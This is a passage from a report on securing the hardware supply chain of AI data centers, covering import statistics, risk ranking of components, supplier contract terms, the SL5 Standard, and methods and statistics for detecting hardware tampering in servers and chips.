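Buyers who can't trace their own equipment often use national trade figures instead. The most detailed figures for data centers come from the Coalition for a Prosperous America (CPA), a producers' lobby that put 2025 imports at $653 billion. CPA added up nine customs categories that also include goods not meant for data centers.

| CPA's category | US imports, 2025 | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 | Other goods in the customs category |
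|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | about $20 billion | 44% | 59% | Batteries for cars, phones and power tools |
| Transformers | $35.4 billion | 27% | 10% | Phone chargers, power supplies, inverters |
| Switchgear | $21.7 billion | 14% | 6% | Control panels for factories |
| Servers | $253 billion | 51% | 4% | Laptops and desktop computers |

(CPA also gives $30 billion for transformers, which fits its $653 billion total better.)

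The server figures are weaker evidence that tariffs and export controls worked than they seem. CPA appears to have used the whole customs category for computers, and in 2020 a large share of those would have been Chinese laptops. Part of the fall from 51% to 4% therefore probably reflects laptop factories moving to Vietnam rather than a change in where servers are made. Customs officials also generally assign a product to the last country where a company substantially transformed it, so a server built in Mexico around a Chinese circuit board can count as entirely Mexican. That means the import data can't confirm or refute the claim in I-Connect007 that the boards in American-branded servers probably come from Asia.

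China's sales to the United States in the broad trade category that covers transformers, which also includes phone chargers, fell from about $4.3 billion in 2020 to $3.6 billion in 2025. But purchases of large transformers rose. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, citing the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, reports that Americans bought over 8,000 high-power Chinese transformers in 2025, up from under 1,500 in 2022. The trade outlet Techstrong IT puts China's share of "certain transformer and switchgear categories" at nearly 30%, without naming the categories. All of these figures could be correct, since large transformers are only part of the broad category. The count of high-power units is the most relevant to data centers, although most of those units presumably went to utilities and other users.

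CPA also argues that Chinese transformers reach the United States through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, China's exports to Vietnam in this category grew by $1.5 billion, and Vietnam's exports to the United States grew by about the same amount. The match is a reasonable ground for the formal investigation CPA wants, but it is weak evidence that anyone rerouted transformers. Vietnamese factories could have put Chinese power supplies into televisions and computers, for example, and made other electrical goods themselves. Serial numbers or the records of individual shipments would settle the question. Thailand's exports to the United States grew by more than twice as much as its imports from China, and CPA accepts that some of the export growth came from real Thai production.

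CPA draws a firmer conclusion about switchgear from Mexico. Over the same period, Mexico sold the United States about 90 times as much switchgear as it bought from China, which rules out large-scale rerouting of finished cabinets. But circuit breakers and relays usually have their own customs codes, so a cabinet from Mexico could still contain a Chinese protective relay, the part that holds the software.

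The battery figures are the most worrying for a cutoff, but the 59% share of lithium-ion imports mostly describes uses other than UPS, such as the large batteries that let a site draw less from the grid at peak times. CPA reports that older lead-acid batteries meet roughly 90% of US demand for UPS. China's position is much stronger further up the chain, where it makes 99% of the world's cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for large storage. Ford is converting a factory in Kentucky to make these batteries, but it licenses the technology from the Chinese company CATL, and the cathode material will almost certainly be Chinese too.

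### How Chinese are the transceivers?

The most quoted figure for China's share of optical transceivers is 56%. Martindale (2026) calls it China's "global market share" in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. The figure matches one in *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), where the market research firm TrendForce estimates Chinese companies' share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Capacity is how much factories could make, not how much they sell.

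Measures of actual sales are slightly higher. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies receive about 60% of the world's revenue from data center transceivers and ship nearly two-thirds of the units, which implies that their average module sells for about three-quarters of the price of the others. Cignal AI also estimates roughly 60%, for a wider group of optical components. Martindale's headline number is therefore about right, although it uses the wrong measure.

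All three firms appear to count modules by company, but customs officials would count many of them differently. Counterpoint Research notes that final assembly and testing for American customers often takes place in Southeast Asia. A data center could therefore get most of its transceivers from Chinese companies while importing very few of them from China.

China's share also depends on the tier of the supply chain. In 2025 Chinese companies had only about 16% of the world's capacity for the lasers in shortest supply, according to TrendForce. Counterpoint Research reports that Chinese module makers buy their signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. China could stop the supply of modules, but they contain parts that the United States and Japan could withhold.

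### From imports to installed equipment

An import share leaves out domestic production and covers only one year's purchases. Equipment already in use may come from a very different mix of countries, especially if it lasts a long time. Suppose China supplies 8% of the transformers Americans buy in a year, and new units make up 4% of all those in service. That year's Chinese units would be only about 0.3% of the installed total. Even a large change in imports would take many years to noticeably change the mix of transformers in the grid.

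For transceivers, by contrast, recent market shares should be a fair guide to what is in use, because shipments are growing quickly. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments will rise from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026. If the annual growth rate is constant, 2026 will account for about 42% of all units shipped in those four years.

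Nearly everything in a new AI campus is recent, so the developer's purchase records would be much better evidence of where the equipment came from than any national average, provided they include the maker and model of each device. National figures can help identify which questions to ask, such as who made the cells in a battery.

### Four questions for each part

Once a buyer knows roughly what a site contains, it has to decide which parts deserve attention. Four questions do most of the work:

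- **Can anyone reprogram it?** A part without software can't carry a hidden instruction, although it can still be badly made.
- **Can anyone reach it from outside?** An internet connection is the obvious route, but a mobile data link, the manufacturer's remote maintenance service or a technician's laptop would also do.
- **What can it control or read?** The answer should include every unit that the same update could reach, since a thousand identical controllers can all fail together.
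- **How fast can the site replace it?** This determines how long a failure or a cutoff would hurt, and how expensive it would be to have chosen the wrong supplier.

The FCC uses something close to the second question in its Covered List, which names equipment it won't approve for sale because of security risks. One entry concerns inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. According to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), the entry covers only inverters that can connect to the utility grid and that contain, or can accept, a part for remote communication or monitoring. This test suits the grid better than a data center, because a UPS inverter that can't feed power to the grid would presumably fall outside the entry, even if the UPS has a network port and protects a whole hall of servers.

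Outside access matters more for spying than for sabotage, because a spy has to get the stolen data out. A saboteur can set a timer before the device leaves the factory, so cutting the device off from the network reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

If a buyer scores each of the four questions from 0 to 3, multiplying the first three scores measures tampering risk better than adding all four, because equipment that scores zero for reprogramming then gets a tampering score of zero. For example, a plain transformer might get 0 for reprogramming, 0 for outside access, 3 for control and 3 for slow replacement, while a transceiver might get 2, 1, 2 and 1. Both add up to 6, even though nobody can hide malicious code in the transformer. Multiplying the first three scores gives the transformer 0 and the transceiver 4. The fourth score mainly belongs in a separate ranking for cutoffs.

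The table applies the questions to seven parts, with the greatest tampering risk first. The answers are judgements about typical products, and a particular product could differ a lot.

| Part | Reprogrammable? | Outside access | What it controls or reads | Time to replace | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Yes | Through the management network | A server's power, firmware and start-up | Hours for firmware; much longer for a chip fixed to the main board | Test and isolate |
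| Cooling controller | Yes | Common, for remote maintenance | Pumps, fans and valves, sometimes for a whole hall | Days to weeks | Isolate and test |
| Grid-connected inverter | Yes | Common, for the maker's monitoring | Power flowing to the site or the grid | Weeks to months | Isolate; replace if it needs the maker's servers |
| Battery system | Electronics yes, cells no | Common, for the maker's monitoring | Charging, shutdown and some fire protection | Months | Isolate the electronics; hold spare modules |
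| Transformer's electronic monitor | Yes | Common | Temperature and oil readings; sometimes a shutdown signal | Days to weeks | Replace |
| Optical transceiver | Yes | Only through the switch | The traffic on one link | Minutes, with a spare | Hold spares; test samples |
| Plain transformer | No | None | Power for much of the site | Often years | Accept the supplier; hold a spare |

The baseboard management controller (BMC) ranks first because it has so much control over the server and a site has thousands of them, often running the same firmware. Switching to another make would help less than it might seem, since the ASPEED chips that dominate the market are already Taiwanese and much of the firmware is American. Checking the firmware and isolating the management network make more sense.

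A cooling controller is much simpler, but it can do physical damage. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the shops to throw away stock. It doesn't mention any involvement by the supplier. The attackers may simply have found controllers they could reach over a network, so isolating controllers should come before changing suppliers.

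Batteries and inverters are harder to judge, because manufacturers often sell them together and monitor them remotely. The cells contain no software, so the concern is whether buyers can get them. The electronics that manage the cells can disconnect the battery or charge it wrongly, and the inverter controls how power flows in and out. A buyer could therefore use Chinese cells but require electronics from elsewhere. If the system won't run without a connection to the manufacturer's servers, the buyer can't fully isolate it and should choose another.

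Buyers should rank the risk of each part, not just of whole products. For example, a transformer usually arrives with a monitor, which holds the software. A rule against "Chinese transformers" would reject both, and the developer may wait years for another transformer. Replacing only the monitor removes most of the tampering risk at little cost, and a transformer can generally run with a different monitor or, for a while, with none. Before treating the transformer as low-risk, the developer should check that no other electronics, such as a voltage regulator, remain on it.

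Transceivers are the most disputed of the seven. Cignal AI argues that they pose "no bona fide security risk" because they have no outside management connection of their own, can't store or analyse the data that passes through them, and are managed by the switch. Many hyperscalers also encrypt the traffic. This is a good argument against the risk of spying, at least where traffic is encrypted, and Fusion Worldwide notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to data. The argument is less convincing about sabotage, because altered firmware could make a module stop working on a chosen date without any outside connection. One failed link is trivial, but a hidden timer in every module of a certain model could stop a training run across the whole site. Spares from a different manufacturer would help against both sabotage and a supply cutoff.

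### Why price and import share mislead

If a buyer ranked these parts by China's share of imports, batteries would come first and servers last, at 4%. The BMC has the greatest tampering risk, but it would rank at the bottom because it is inside the server. Its flaws may also have nothing to do with China. The vulnerable AMI firmware, for example, is American. Ranking by price is no better, because it would put servers first only for their accelerators and put the cheap controllers that run the pumps near the bottom.

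Import share is a more reasonable guide to cutoffs, since a country can withhold only what it supplies, but it doesn't measure how long a site would have to wait for a replacement. China's import share is 59% for lithium-ion batteries and 10% for CPA's transformer category, but a site could probably find other batteries, at a higher price, long before it could get another large transformer.

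## Writing security requirements for suppliers

A ranking of risky parts affects suppliers only once it is written into their contracts. Perkins Coie's *Procurement & Vendor Risk Checklist* (2026), a law firm's guide for data center companies, calls contracts the primary way to allocate operational and regulatory risk. The main official guide to the security terms is NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161, 2022). It advises buyers to define these terms alongside performance, schedule and cost, before they ask for bids. Suppliers also have the most reason to agree to the terms at that stage.

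### From a ranked list to a contract

The buyer starts with an inventory of its direct suppliers. NIST's format, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces, lists the contract, the product, the systems that use it and how critical those systems are. If a supplier changes hands or someone finds a flaw in its firmware, the buyer can look up which systems may be affected.

Before choosing a supplier, the buyer researches it and asks it questions. SP 800-161 (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) includes a questionnaire for deciding what an assessment should cover, and NIST released a fillable version in December 2025. SP 800-161 suggests looking at who owns the supplier, which country's laws apply to it, its security record and what alternatives the market offers. It also warns against treating this first assessment as exhaustive.

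Contract clauses can then specify which security measures are mandatory, what evidence the buyer will accept and how it will check compliance. A clause that only requires a "secure" controller leaves all of this open to argument. The table gives example terms for some of the parts ranked earlier. These terms don't come from any standard.

| Part | Requirement | Evidence | If the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
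| BMC | Runs only firmware the buyer has approved | Attestation; an attempt to load unapproved firmware | Supplier fixes the firmware or replaces the boards |
| Cooling controller | Accepts remote connections only when site staff open them | A network test at delivery | Buyer withholds the final payment |
| Battery system | Works without the maker's servers | A trial run with outside connections cut | Buyer rejects the system |
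| Transformer | Has a monitor from an approved maker and no other programmable parts | Parts list; inspection at delivery | Supplier replaces the monitor |
| Optical transceiver | Has the same firmware in every unit of a model | Tests on a sample | Supplier replaces the batch |

Perkins Coie recommends checking that remedies and termination rights match the actual impact of a failure. They often won't match. For example, a refund for a $2,000 controller would cover little of the loss if the controller shut down a hall of servers. Withholding payment until the equipment passes its tests is probably more useful, because the buyer doesn't have to prove a loss or go to court.

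### After delivery

Many of the risks arise after delivery, when the supplier updates the equipment or sends someone to repair it. A contract can require the supplier to hand over each update as a file, so that the buyer can test it before installing it. Known flaws remain unpatched during testing, so the contract also needs a faster route for urgent fixes. A buyer that took months to approve a fix for the AMI flaw, for example, would have left its servers exposed to anyone who had read about the flaw.

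NIST suggests agreements that restrict outsiders' remote access to vetted people at certain times and places. It also says the supplier's maintenance staff should meet the same personnel requirements as the buyer's own employees. For a cooling controller, the agreement could require that the technician's remote connection stay off until site staff open it and close when the job is done.

A supplier's ownership can also change during a contract. NIST wants buyers to have a policy for this and suggests following public announcements or messages from the supplier. A private company may not announce a change, so requiring notice in the contract is safer. NIST also recommends a right to terminate when a new risk can't be reduced to an acceptable level. Termination stops future deliveries, but the site may still have hundreds of controllers that need updates from the new owner. The buyer could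 therefore have the supplier deposit its source code with a third party, who would release it to the buyer if the company were sold to an unacceptable owner.

Audit rights let the buyer inspect a supplier's records or visit its factories. TechInformed reports that joint guidance from the US National Security Agency lists audit rights and continuity requirements among the terms to include in contracts for AI services. Both also make sense in hardware contracts. But audits are only useful if the buyer sends people who know what to look for, and many developers probably don't employ such people.

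### One clause, two subcontractors

Suppose a cloud company orders 10,000 servers. Its contract with the server maker requires 90 days' notice before production of any part that runs firmware moves to a new factory or the part's maker changes owner, and lets the cloud company inspect the new factory. The server maker buys its main boards from another company, which buys the BMC chips from a third.

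The clause is strong against the server maker because the server maker signed it and hopes for another order, and because the cloud company can hold back payment.

When the server maker copies the clause into its contract with the board maker, the board maker owes the duty to the server maker, not the cloud company. The cloud company generally can't enforce a contract it didn't sign, so it relies on the server maker to pass on notices and demand inspections. If the server maker takes three weeks to forward a notice, the cloud company has 69 days left. The board maker may also refuse a visit from the cloud company, especially if it builds boards for the cloud company's rivals in the same factory.

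The clause does little to bind the chip maker, which sells a standard product to many board makers on its own terms. The chip maker might agree to give 30 days' notice of a new factory but refuse to give notice of a new owner or allow inspections. The board maker could refuse to buy the chip, but this is hard because ASPEED dominates the market. It is more likely to accept the weaker terms and hope that nobody asks about them.

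The possible compensation also shrinks along the way. If the chips cost $15 each, the chip maker is paid $150,000 for the whole order. Supply contracts often cap damages at the price paid, so that could be the most anyone recovers from the chip maker, even if altered chips idle a site worth billions.

The official wording weakens in a similar way. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures (or "controls"), includes an optional control that requires subcontractors' contracts to include the controls in the main contractor's contract. SP 800-161 calls for this "if and when applicable". The SL5 Standard applies it to "relevant" subcontractors, though it adds checks on suppliers two or three steps away from the buyer. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a company that stamps steel for racks doesn't need a firmware clause, but this wording lets the companies in the chain decide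 which subcontractors are relevant.

The cloud company can recover some of the force its requirements lose down the supply chain by making the server maker liable for any failure further down, whatever the subcontracts say. The server maker would charge for the risk, but it would also have a reason to look for chips on better terms. For a few critical parts, the cloud company could contract directly with the chip maker, or buy the chips itself and send them to the board maker.

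The cloud company can also rely less on notice from its suppliers and more on how the device works. A BMC that rejects firmware the cloud company hasn't approved will keep doing so after its maker is sold. But this wouldn't help if someone altered the chip's circuits, so the cloud company would still want to know about a new factory.

### What the SL5 Standard adds

The SL5 Standard is the most ambitious attempt to write such requirements for AI. A non-profit task force published version 0.1 in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The standard assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level of protection within six months of deciding to do so. The first version therefore concentrates on measures that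 take years to arrange.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning that it takes NIST's controls and adds instructions where AI needs something different. Its two sections on purchasing and supply chains contain 14 controls. In ten of them, the added instructions begin by telling the reader to apply SP 800-161. Most of the new material is in the other four, and nearly all of it concerns accelerators:

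- **Contract terms.** The accelerator must have a built-in identity, encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only authorised code, prove what firmware it is running and resist tampering. It must also be able to block the server's main processor from reading its memory.
- **Testing before acceptance.** The buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the memory block works, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The standard doesn't set the size of the sample.
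- **Tamper protection in use.** The protection has to cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the circuits that do the computing. A chip that detects tampering might erase its data.
- **Tamper protection during production.** Chip companies must protect the accelerator during design, manufacturing and integration, because someone who alters it in the factory could bypass all the other defences.

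The contract terms also require shielded racks for the most sensitive systems. The production requirement is the hardest to enforce, because a buyer can test whether a finished chip rejects unsigned firmware but has to rely on the supplier's account of much of what happened in the factory.

The standard gives a sentence or two each to the supplier inventory, duties for subcontractors, continuing assessment of suppliers, physical inspection and counterfeit prevention, and leaves most of the detail to SP 800-161. To prevent counterfeits, the standard recommends lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. It also mentions the Trusted Foundry program, a US government scheme for trusted chip production that private companies can use only when they work for the government.

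As a result, the standard adds the most about accelerators and very little about the BMC and the cooling controller, which ranked highest for tampering risk. This emphasis makes some sense in a first version, because nobody can add these features to a finished chip. But a developer who used only the SL5 Standard would still have to write most of the terms in the table above.

Buyers also can't yet get everything the standard requires. According to the task force, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's processor, and chip companies' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. It lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open problem. For now, buyers can use these requirements mostly in negotiations over future chips.

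### What official standards cover

SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 are voluntary for private companies, but contracts can make them binding. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* explains that federal contractors must implement SP 800-53 under the government's purchasing rules and FedRAMP, its approval program for cloud services. Some government purchases also require SP 800-161. So a cloud company that sells to the government may already have many of these terms in its contracts, while a developer with only private tenants may have none.

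Neither document deals specifically with AI data centers, but NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, does. In it, Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors or enable sabotage, and that intense demand has produced a "concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". The draft has no contract terms for the supply chain or the facility's controls because they leave both to a separate effort. The supply chain, operational technology and construction were on the agenda of NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* workshop a few days before the draft appeared.

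Comments on the draft closed on September 25. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published a final version or the companion work on supply chains. Its newer publications cover other subjects. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, covers AI agents that take actions nobody told them to take ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). The document's definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it would not cover an agent that someone controlled through tampered equipment. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against AI systems, which is open for comment until December 18.

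The closest recent work on hardware is NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (September 1, 2026). Workshop participants from industry, academia and government wanted common standards with several levels of assurance, ways to trace a chip throughout its life, and purchasing requirements that reward secure suppliers. These are priorities for future standards, so a buyer can't put them in a contract yet.

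### Buyers with little leverage

In its gap analysis of February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of audit report for service companies. FAI found that they work well in the environments they were written for but that none was designed for AI training. For example, they have no shared vocabulary for the theft of model weights, and they rely on a site being able to inspect traffic at points that don't exist in the networks between accelerators.

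The FAI analysis also notes that buyers have less leverage because only a few companies make the main AI hardware, a problem that better-worded requirements can't solve. A small cloud company that insists on inspecting Nvidia's suppliers can easily lose its place in the queue to a competitor that doesn't. Hyperscalers have more leverage, especially when they design their own chips.

Buyers who ask early have a better chance of getting what they want, and some can avoid negotiating. For instance, the SL5 Standard suggests running only combined blocks of code that have been checked for ways to leak data. This could compensate for a missing hardware feature without the vendor's help, but it would complicate the software.

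Nvidia is also setting requirements for other suppliers. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) describes a program that sets technical requirements for batteries and liquid cooling and involves Hitachi Energy, Tesla, LG and Vertiv, among others. If Nvidia included strong security terms in such a program, they could apply to suppliers that a single developer would struggle to persuade. Buyers would then depend on Nvidia's judgement about cooling and power as well as chips.

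Developers' leverage over suppliers varies by part. They can usually choose between several makers of cooling controllers or transformer monitors, so they should be able to insist on strict terms for these. Transformers are scarce, but a plain transformer needs few security terms. The hardest cases are accelerators and BMC chips, which carry high risk and have few alternative suppliers.

### One standard or many contracts

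The FAI analysis finds that AI companies either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, without a proven basis for assessing them. A common standard would make it easier to compare suppliers. It would also give buyers more leverage, because a clause in every tender is harder for a supplier to ignore than one developer's clause. Rival companies that privately agreed on their terms might breach competition law, which is one reason to have a public body write the standard. IAPS wants NIST to write it with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

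Common terms also help conceal the buyer. SP 800-161 suggests that buyers hide what a component is for, or who is buying it, so that an attacker can't tell which units to alter. A developer that demands unusual audits and special firmware reveals this information. If every customer had the same terms, a compromised supplier would find it harder to pick out the servers going to a frontier AI company.

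The main drawbacks of a common standard are delay and compromise. SP 800-239 is still a draft, and companies are ordering equipment now. A standard that every supplier can meet may be too weak for the most sensitive sites and much too strict for others. If the standard doesn't address a weakness, every site that follows it may have that weakness.

Overlays seem the best compromise, and both the FAI analysis and the SL5 task force favour them. A buyer would start with an established baseline (the FAI analysis suggests NIST's controls for high-impact systems) and add terms for the parts that need more protection. Small developers could adopt the baseline as it is. A hyperscaler could negotiate further terms for BMCs, for example, without writing new contracts for parts such as pumps.

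### Certificates and box-ticking

Buyers also need evidence that suppliers meet the standard. SP 800-161 accepts certificates, site visits, outside assessments and the supplier's own statement, and recommends more rigorous checks for more critical products. A supplier's statement may be enough for a plain electrical transformer, but it would be weak evidence for a BMC.

Certificates save a lot of work, because one audit can serve a hundred buyers, most of whom could never visit the factory. But suppliers may learn to satisfy the auditor, and buyers may stop checking for themselves. Many certificates also assess a company's procedures without testing its products. A company could keep perfect records of who signs its firmware and still ship a controller that accepts unsigned code. A sample test like the one in the SL5 Standard would find this flaw quickly.

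It also matters who certifies compliance. The SL5 task force lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, but admits it doesn't know whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification by suppliers deserves at least as much doubt, since suppliers lose sales if they fail certification.

The SL5 Standard sets stricter requirements for devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Each device must use a cryptographic module validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Every connection must also pass through at least two of these devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw the testers missed in one product is less likely to expose the traffic.

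Buyers could make other certificates more useful by requiring that each one list the exact firmware version and factory, and lapse when either changes. Otherwise a supplier could certify one version of a controller and deliver another.

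## Checking servers, chips and network equipment for tampering

A contract can give a buyer the right to test equipment, but the buyer still has to decide which tests to run and on how many units. The checks begin at delivery and continue while the equipment is in use. Staff examine the seals and custody records, inspect the boards and test the electronics. They then compare the firmware with a version the supplier has signed, set each server to verify its own software when it starts, collect attestations and monitor the management network. The hardware checks are slow and sometimes destroy the part, so buyers mostly run them on samples. The software checks are easy enough to run on every machine.

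### Seals, boards and X-rays

A tamper-evident seal is a numbered strip or sticker that breaks or changes appearance when someone opens the package. The factory sends the seal numbers to the buyer separately from the goods, and the carriers record who held the shipment and when. If a number doesn't match, or the records show an unexplained delay in a warehouse, the buyer can set the shipment aside. These checks catch swapped boxes and careless tampering, but they miss anything that happened before the factory closed the box, and a skilled team may be able to replace a seal.

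*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) recounts a widely reported case in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment in transit, added monitoring hardware and resealed the packages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked attribute the practice to the US National Security Agency (NSA), so buyers outside the United States have reason to check American equipment too.

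After unpacking a server, staff can photograph the main board and compare it with reference images and the parts list. X-rays show hidden components, such as one underneath a chip or between the layers of the board. These inspections can find an extra part, a missing part or a chip of the wrong size, but not altered firmware or a changed circuit inside a chip that looks normal from the outside.

The result also depends on which board is used for comparison. If a factory added a part to every board, a "good" board from that factory would have it too, so the buyer should compare boards with the original design files as well. Board makers often substitute small parts when one brand runs short, and these harmless changes cause false alarms.

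### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published the most famous allegation of hardware tampering. *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips, the kind of part that these inspections should find, to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. According to the article, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and the chips worked through the BMC. The article cited 17 anonymous sources who confirmed parts of the story.

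Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the article's claims in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt these denials. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of boards, including types that the companies in the article had bought, and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert quoted in the article, later said that the attack it described was uncomfortably close to hypothetical examples FitzPatrick had given one of the reporters.

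*The Long Hack*, Robertson and Riley's 2021 follow-up, drew on more than 50 people, some of them named, and covered firmware in more detail than their first article. They reported that the Pentagon had found malicious code in the start-up chips of Supermicro servers in 2010, and that the FBI had later warned some companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations", and the NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident. Bloomberg has stood by both articles.

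After eight years, nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board. This is strong evidence against the tampering claim, because used Supermicro servers are easy to buy and a researcher who found an altered one would become famous. It isn't proof, since an attacker might have altered only a few boards, and a government that found them might have kept them secret. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that this kind of attack is feasible by hiding a small chip inside a Cisco firewall using about $200 of equipment.

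The added chips are therefore possible but unproven. The firmware claims also lack public proof but seem more plausible, because an attacker who can change the firmware has little need to add a chip that an inspector could photograph.

### Testing and imaging the chips

In an electrical test, engineers power up a chip, feed it known inputs and check the outputs. This finds faulty chips and many counterfeits, but it usually misses a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a rare trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could take up to 585 years to find it.

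Engineers can also measure a chip's power use or emissions and compare them with those of a known-good "golden" chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such measurements typically miss additions smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. Methods have presumably improved since then, but chips have also grown. In an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, a ten-thousandth is 10 million transistors, and a useful backdoor can be far smaller.

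Some testing can continue after installation. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to deal with chips that silently return wrong results. Running the same calculation on two chips would also expose a chip that someone had altered to make errors, unless both had the same alteration.

To find very small changes, researchers have to look at the circuits themselves. In the best-known experiment, a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy examined four chips in 2023, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips mostly from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. The team polished and etched the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each cell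 with the design file.

The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. Each file had ten changes, according to the dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Six replaced working cells and four replaced filler cells, which only take up space. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the other researchers, who didn't know where the changes were, found 37 of the 40. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where they found only seven of the ten changes.

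The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. That is manageable for these small chips, but at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

The Bochum team hoped that cleaner images and better software would catch the remaining changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with an improved method, which found all the changes in the original test but raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. The paper also identified pairs of cells that do different jobs but look practically identical in the images. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In most of the lookalike pairs, one cell gives the reverse of the other's output. Sharper images alone won't separate these cells, because their visible features are in the same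 places.

Dorschel and colleagues replaced two cells in the design of a small open-source processor with lookalikes. In simulation, the altered processor treated all software as if it had the highest privileges, but they never manufactured the chip. Their study assumes an attacker who can only swap one standard cell for another. A fully malicious factory could make other changes, some of which need even more expensive imaging to detect.

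Chip designers can make swapped cells easier to detect by avoiding the confusing ones. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A factory could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it wouldn't look enough like any cell in the approved design to hide the change.

Leading accelerators have much smaller features than any of these chips, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem gets worse as features shrink. The imaging is also slow, destroys the chip, and requires design data that a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to give its customers. It is therefore mostly practical for chip companies and for hyperscalers that design their own chips.

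### How many units to test

Because some tests destroy the part and others take hours, a buyer needs to know how much a sample can show. Suppose a share *p* of the units is altered and the test always finds the change. A randomly chosen unit is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* units are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

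To be 95% confident of testing at least one altered unit, the buyer needs the smallest sample size *n* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ no more than 0.05, where *p* is the fraction of units altered. This is 299 units if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are, or roughly 3 divided by *p*. The buyer has to choose the units at random, because a dishonest supplier would pick unaltered ones.

Real tests sometimes miss the change. If a test detects it in a share *s* of altered units, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, and the number of tests needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/*s*. The table shows how many tests are needed for 95% confidence. One example uses *s* = 70% because that was the Bochum team's detection rate for individual changes at 28 nanometres.

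| Altered units | Perfect test | Test finds 70% | Test finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a large order | 299 | 427 | 598 |
| 0.1% of a large order | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,990 |
| One unit among 100,000 | 95,000 | Impossible; at most a 70% chance | Impossible; at most a 50% chance |

The last row shows why sampling fails against a single altered unit. The chance of finding it equals the share of units the buyer tests, which is 0.3% for a sample of 299 and 3% for a sample of 2,995. To reach 95%, the buyer would have to test 95,000 of the 100,000 units. If the test destroys the units, only 5,000 would be left to install.

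The table also assumes that a test's misses are random, such as those caused by a speck of dust on one image. But with lookalike cells, a test that misses the change in one unit will miss it in all of them. If there is a 50% chance that a method can't detect a kind of change, no number of tests with that method can raise the chance of finding it above 50%. Combining two different methods would help more than doubling the sample.

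False alarms also make tampering harder to find. If a test wrongly flags 1% of clean units, a sample of 2,995 will produce about 30 false alarms. If 0.1% of the units are altered, the sample will also contain about three altered ones. Investigators would have to check about 33 flagged units to find those three, and they might be tempted to dismiss all the flags as false alarms.

Sampling is therefore better at catching sabotage than spying. An attacker who wants to shut down a whole site has to alter many machines, and a sample of a few hundred has a good chance of including one of them. A spy may need only one well-placed server, so the buyer needs to check every unit, even if each check is less thorough.

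### Firmware and secure start-up

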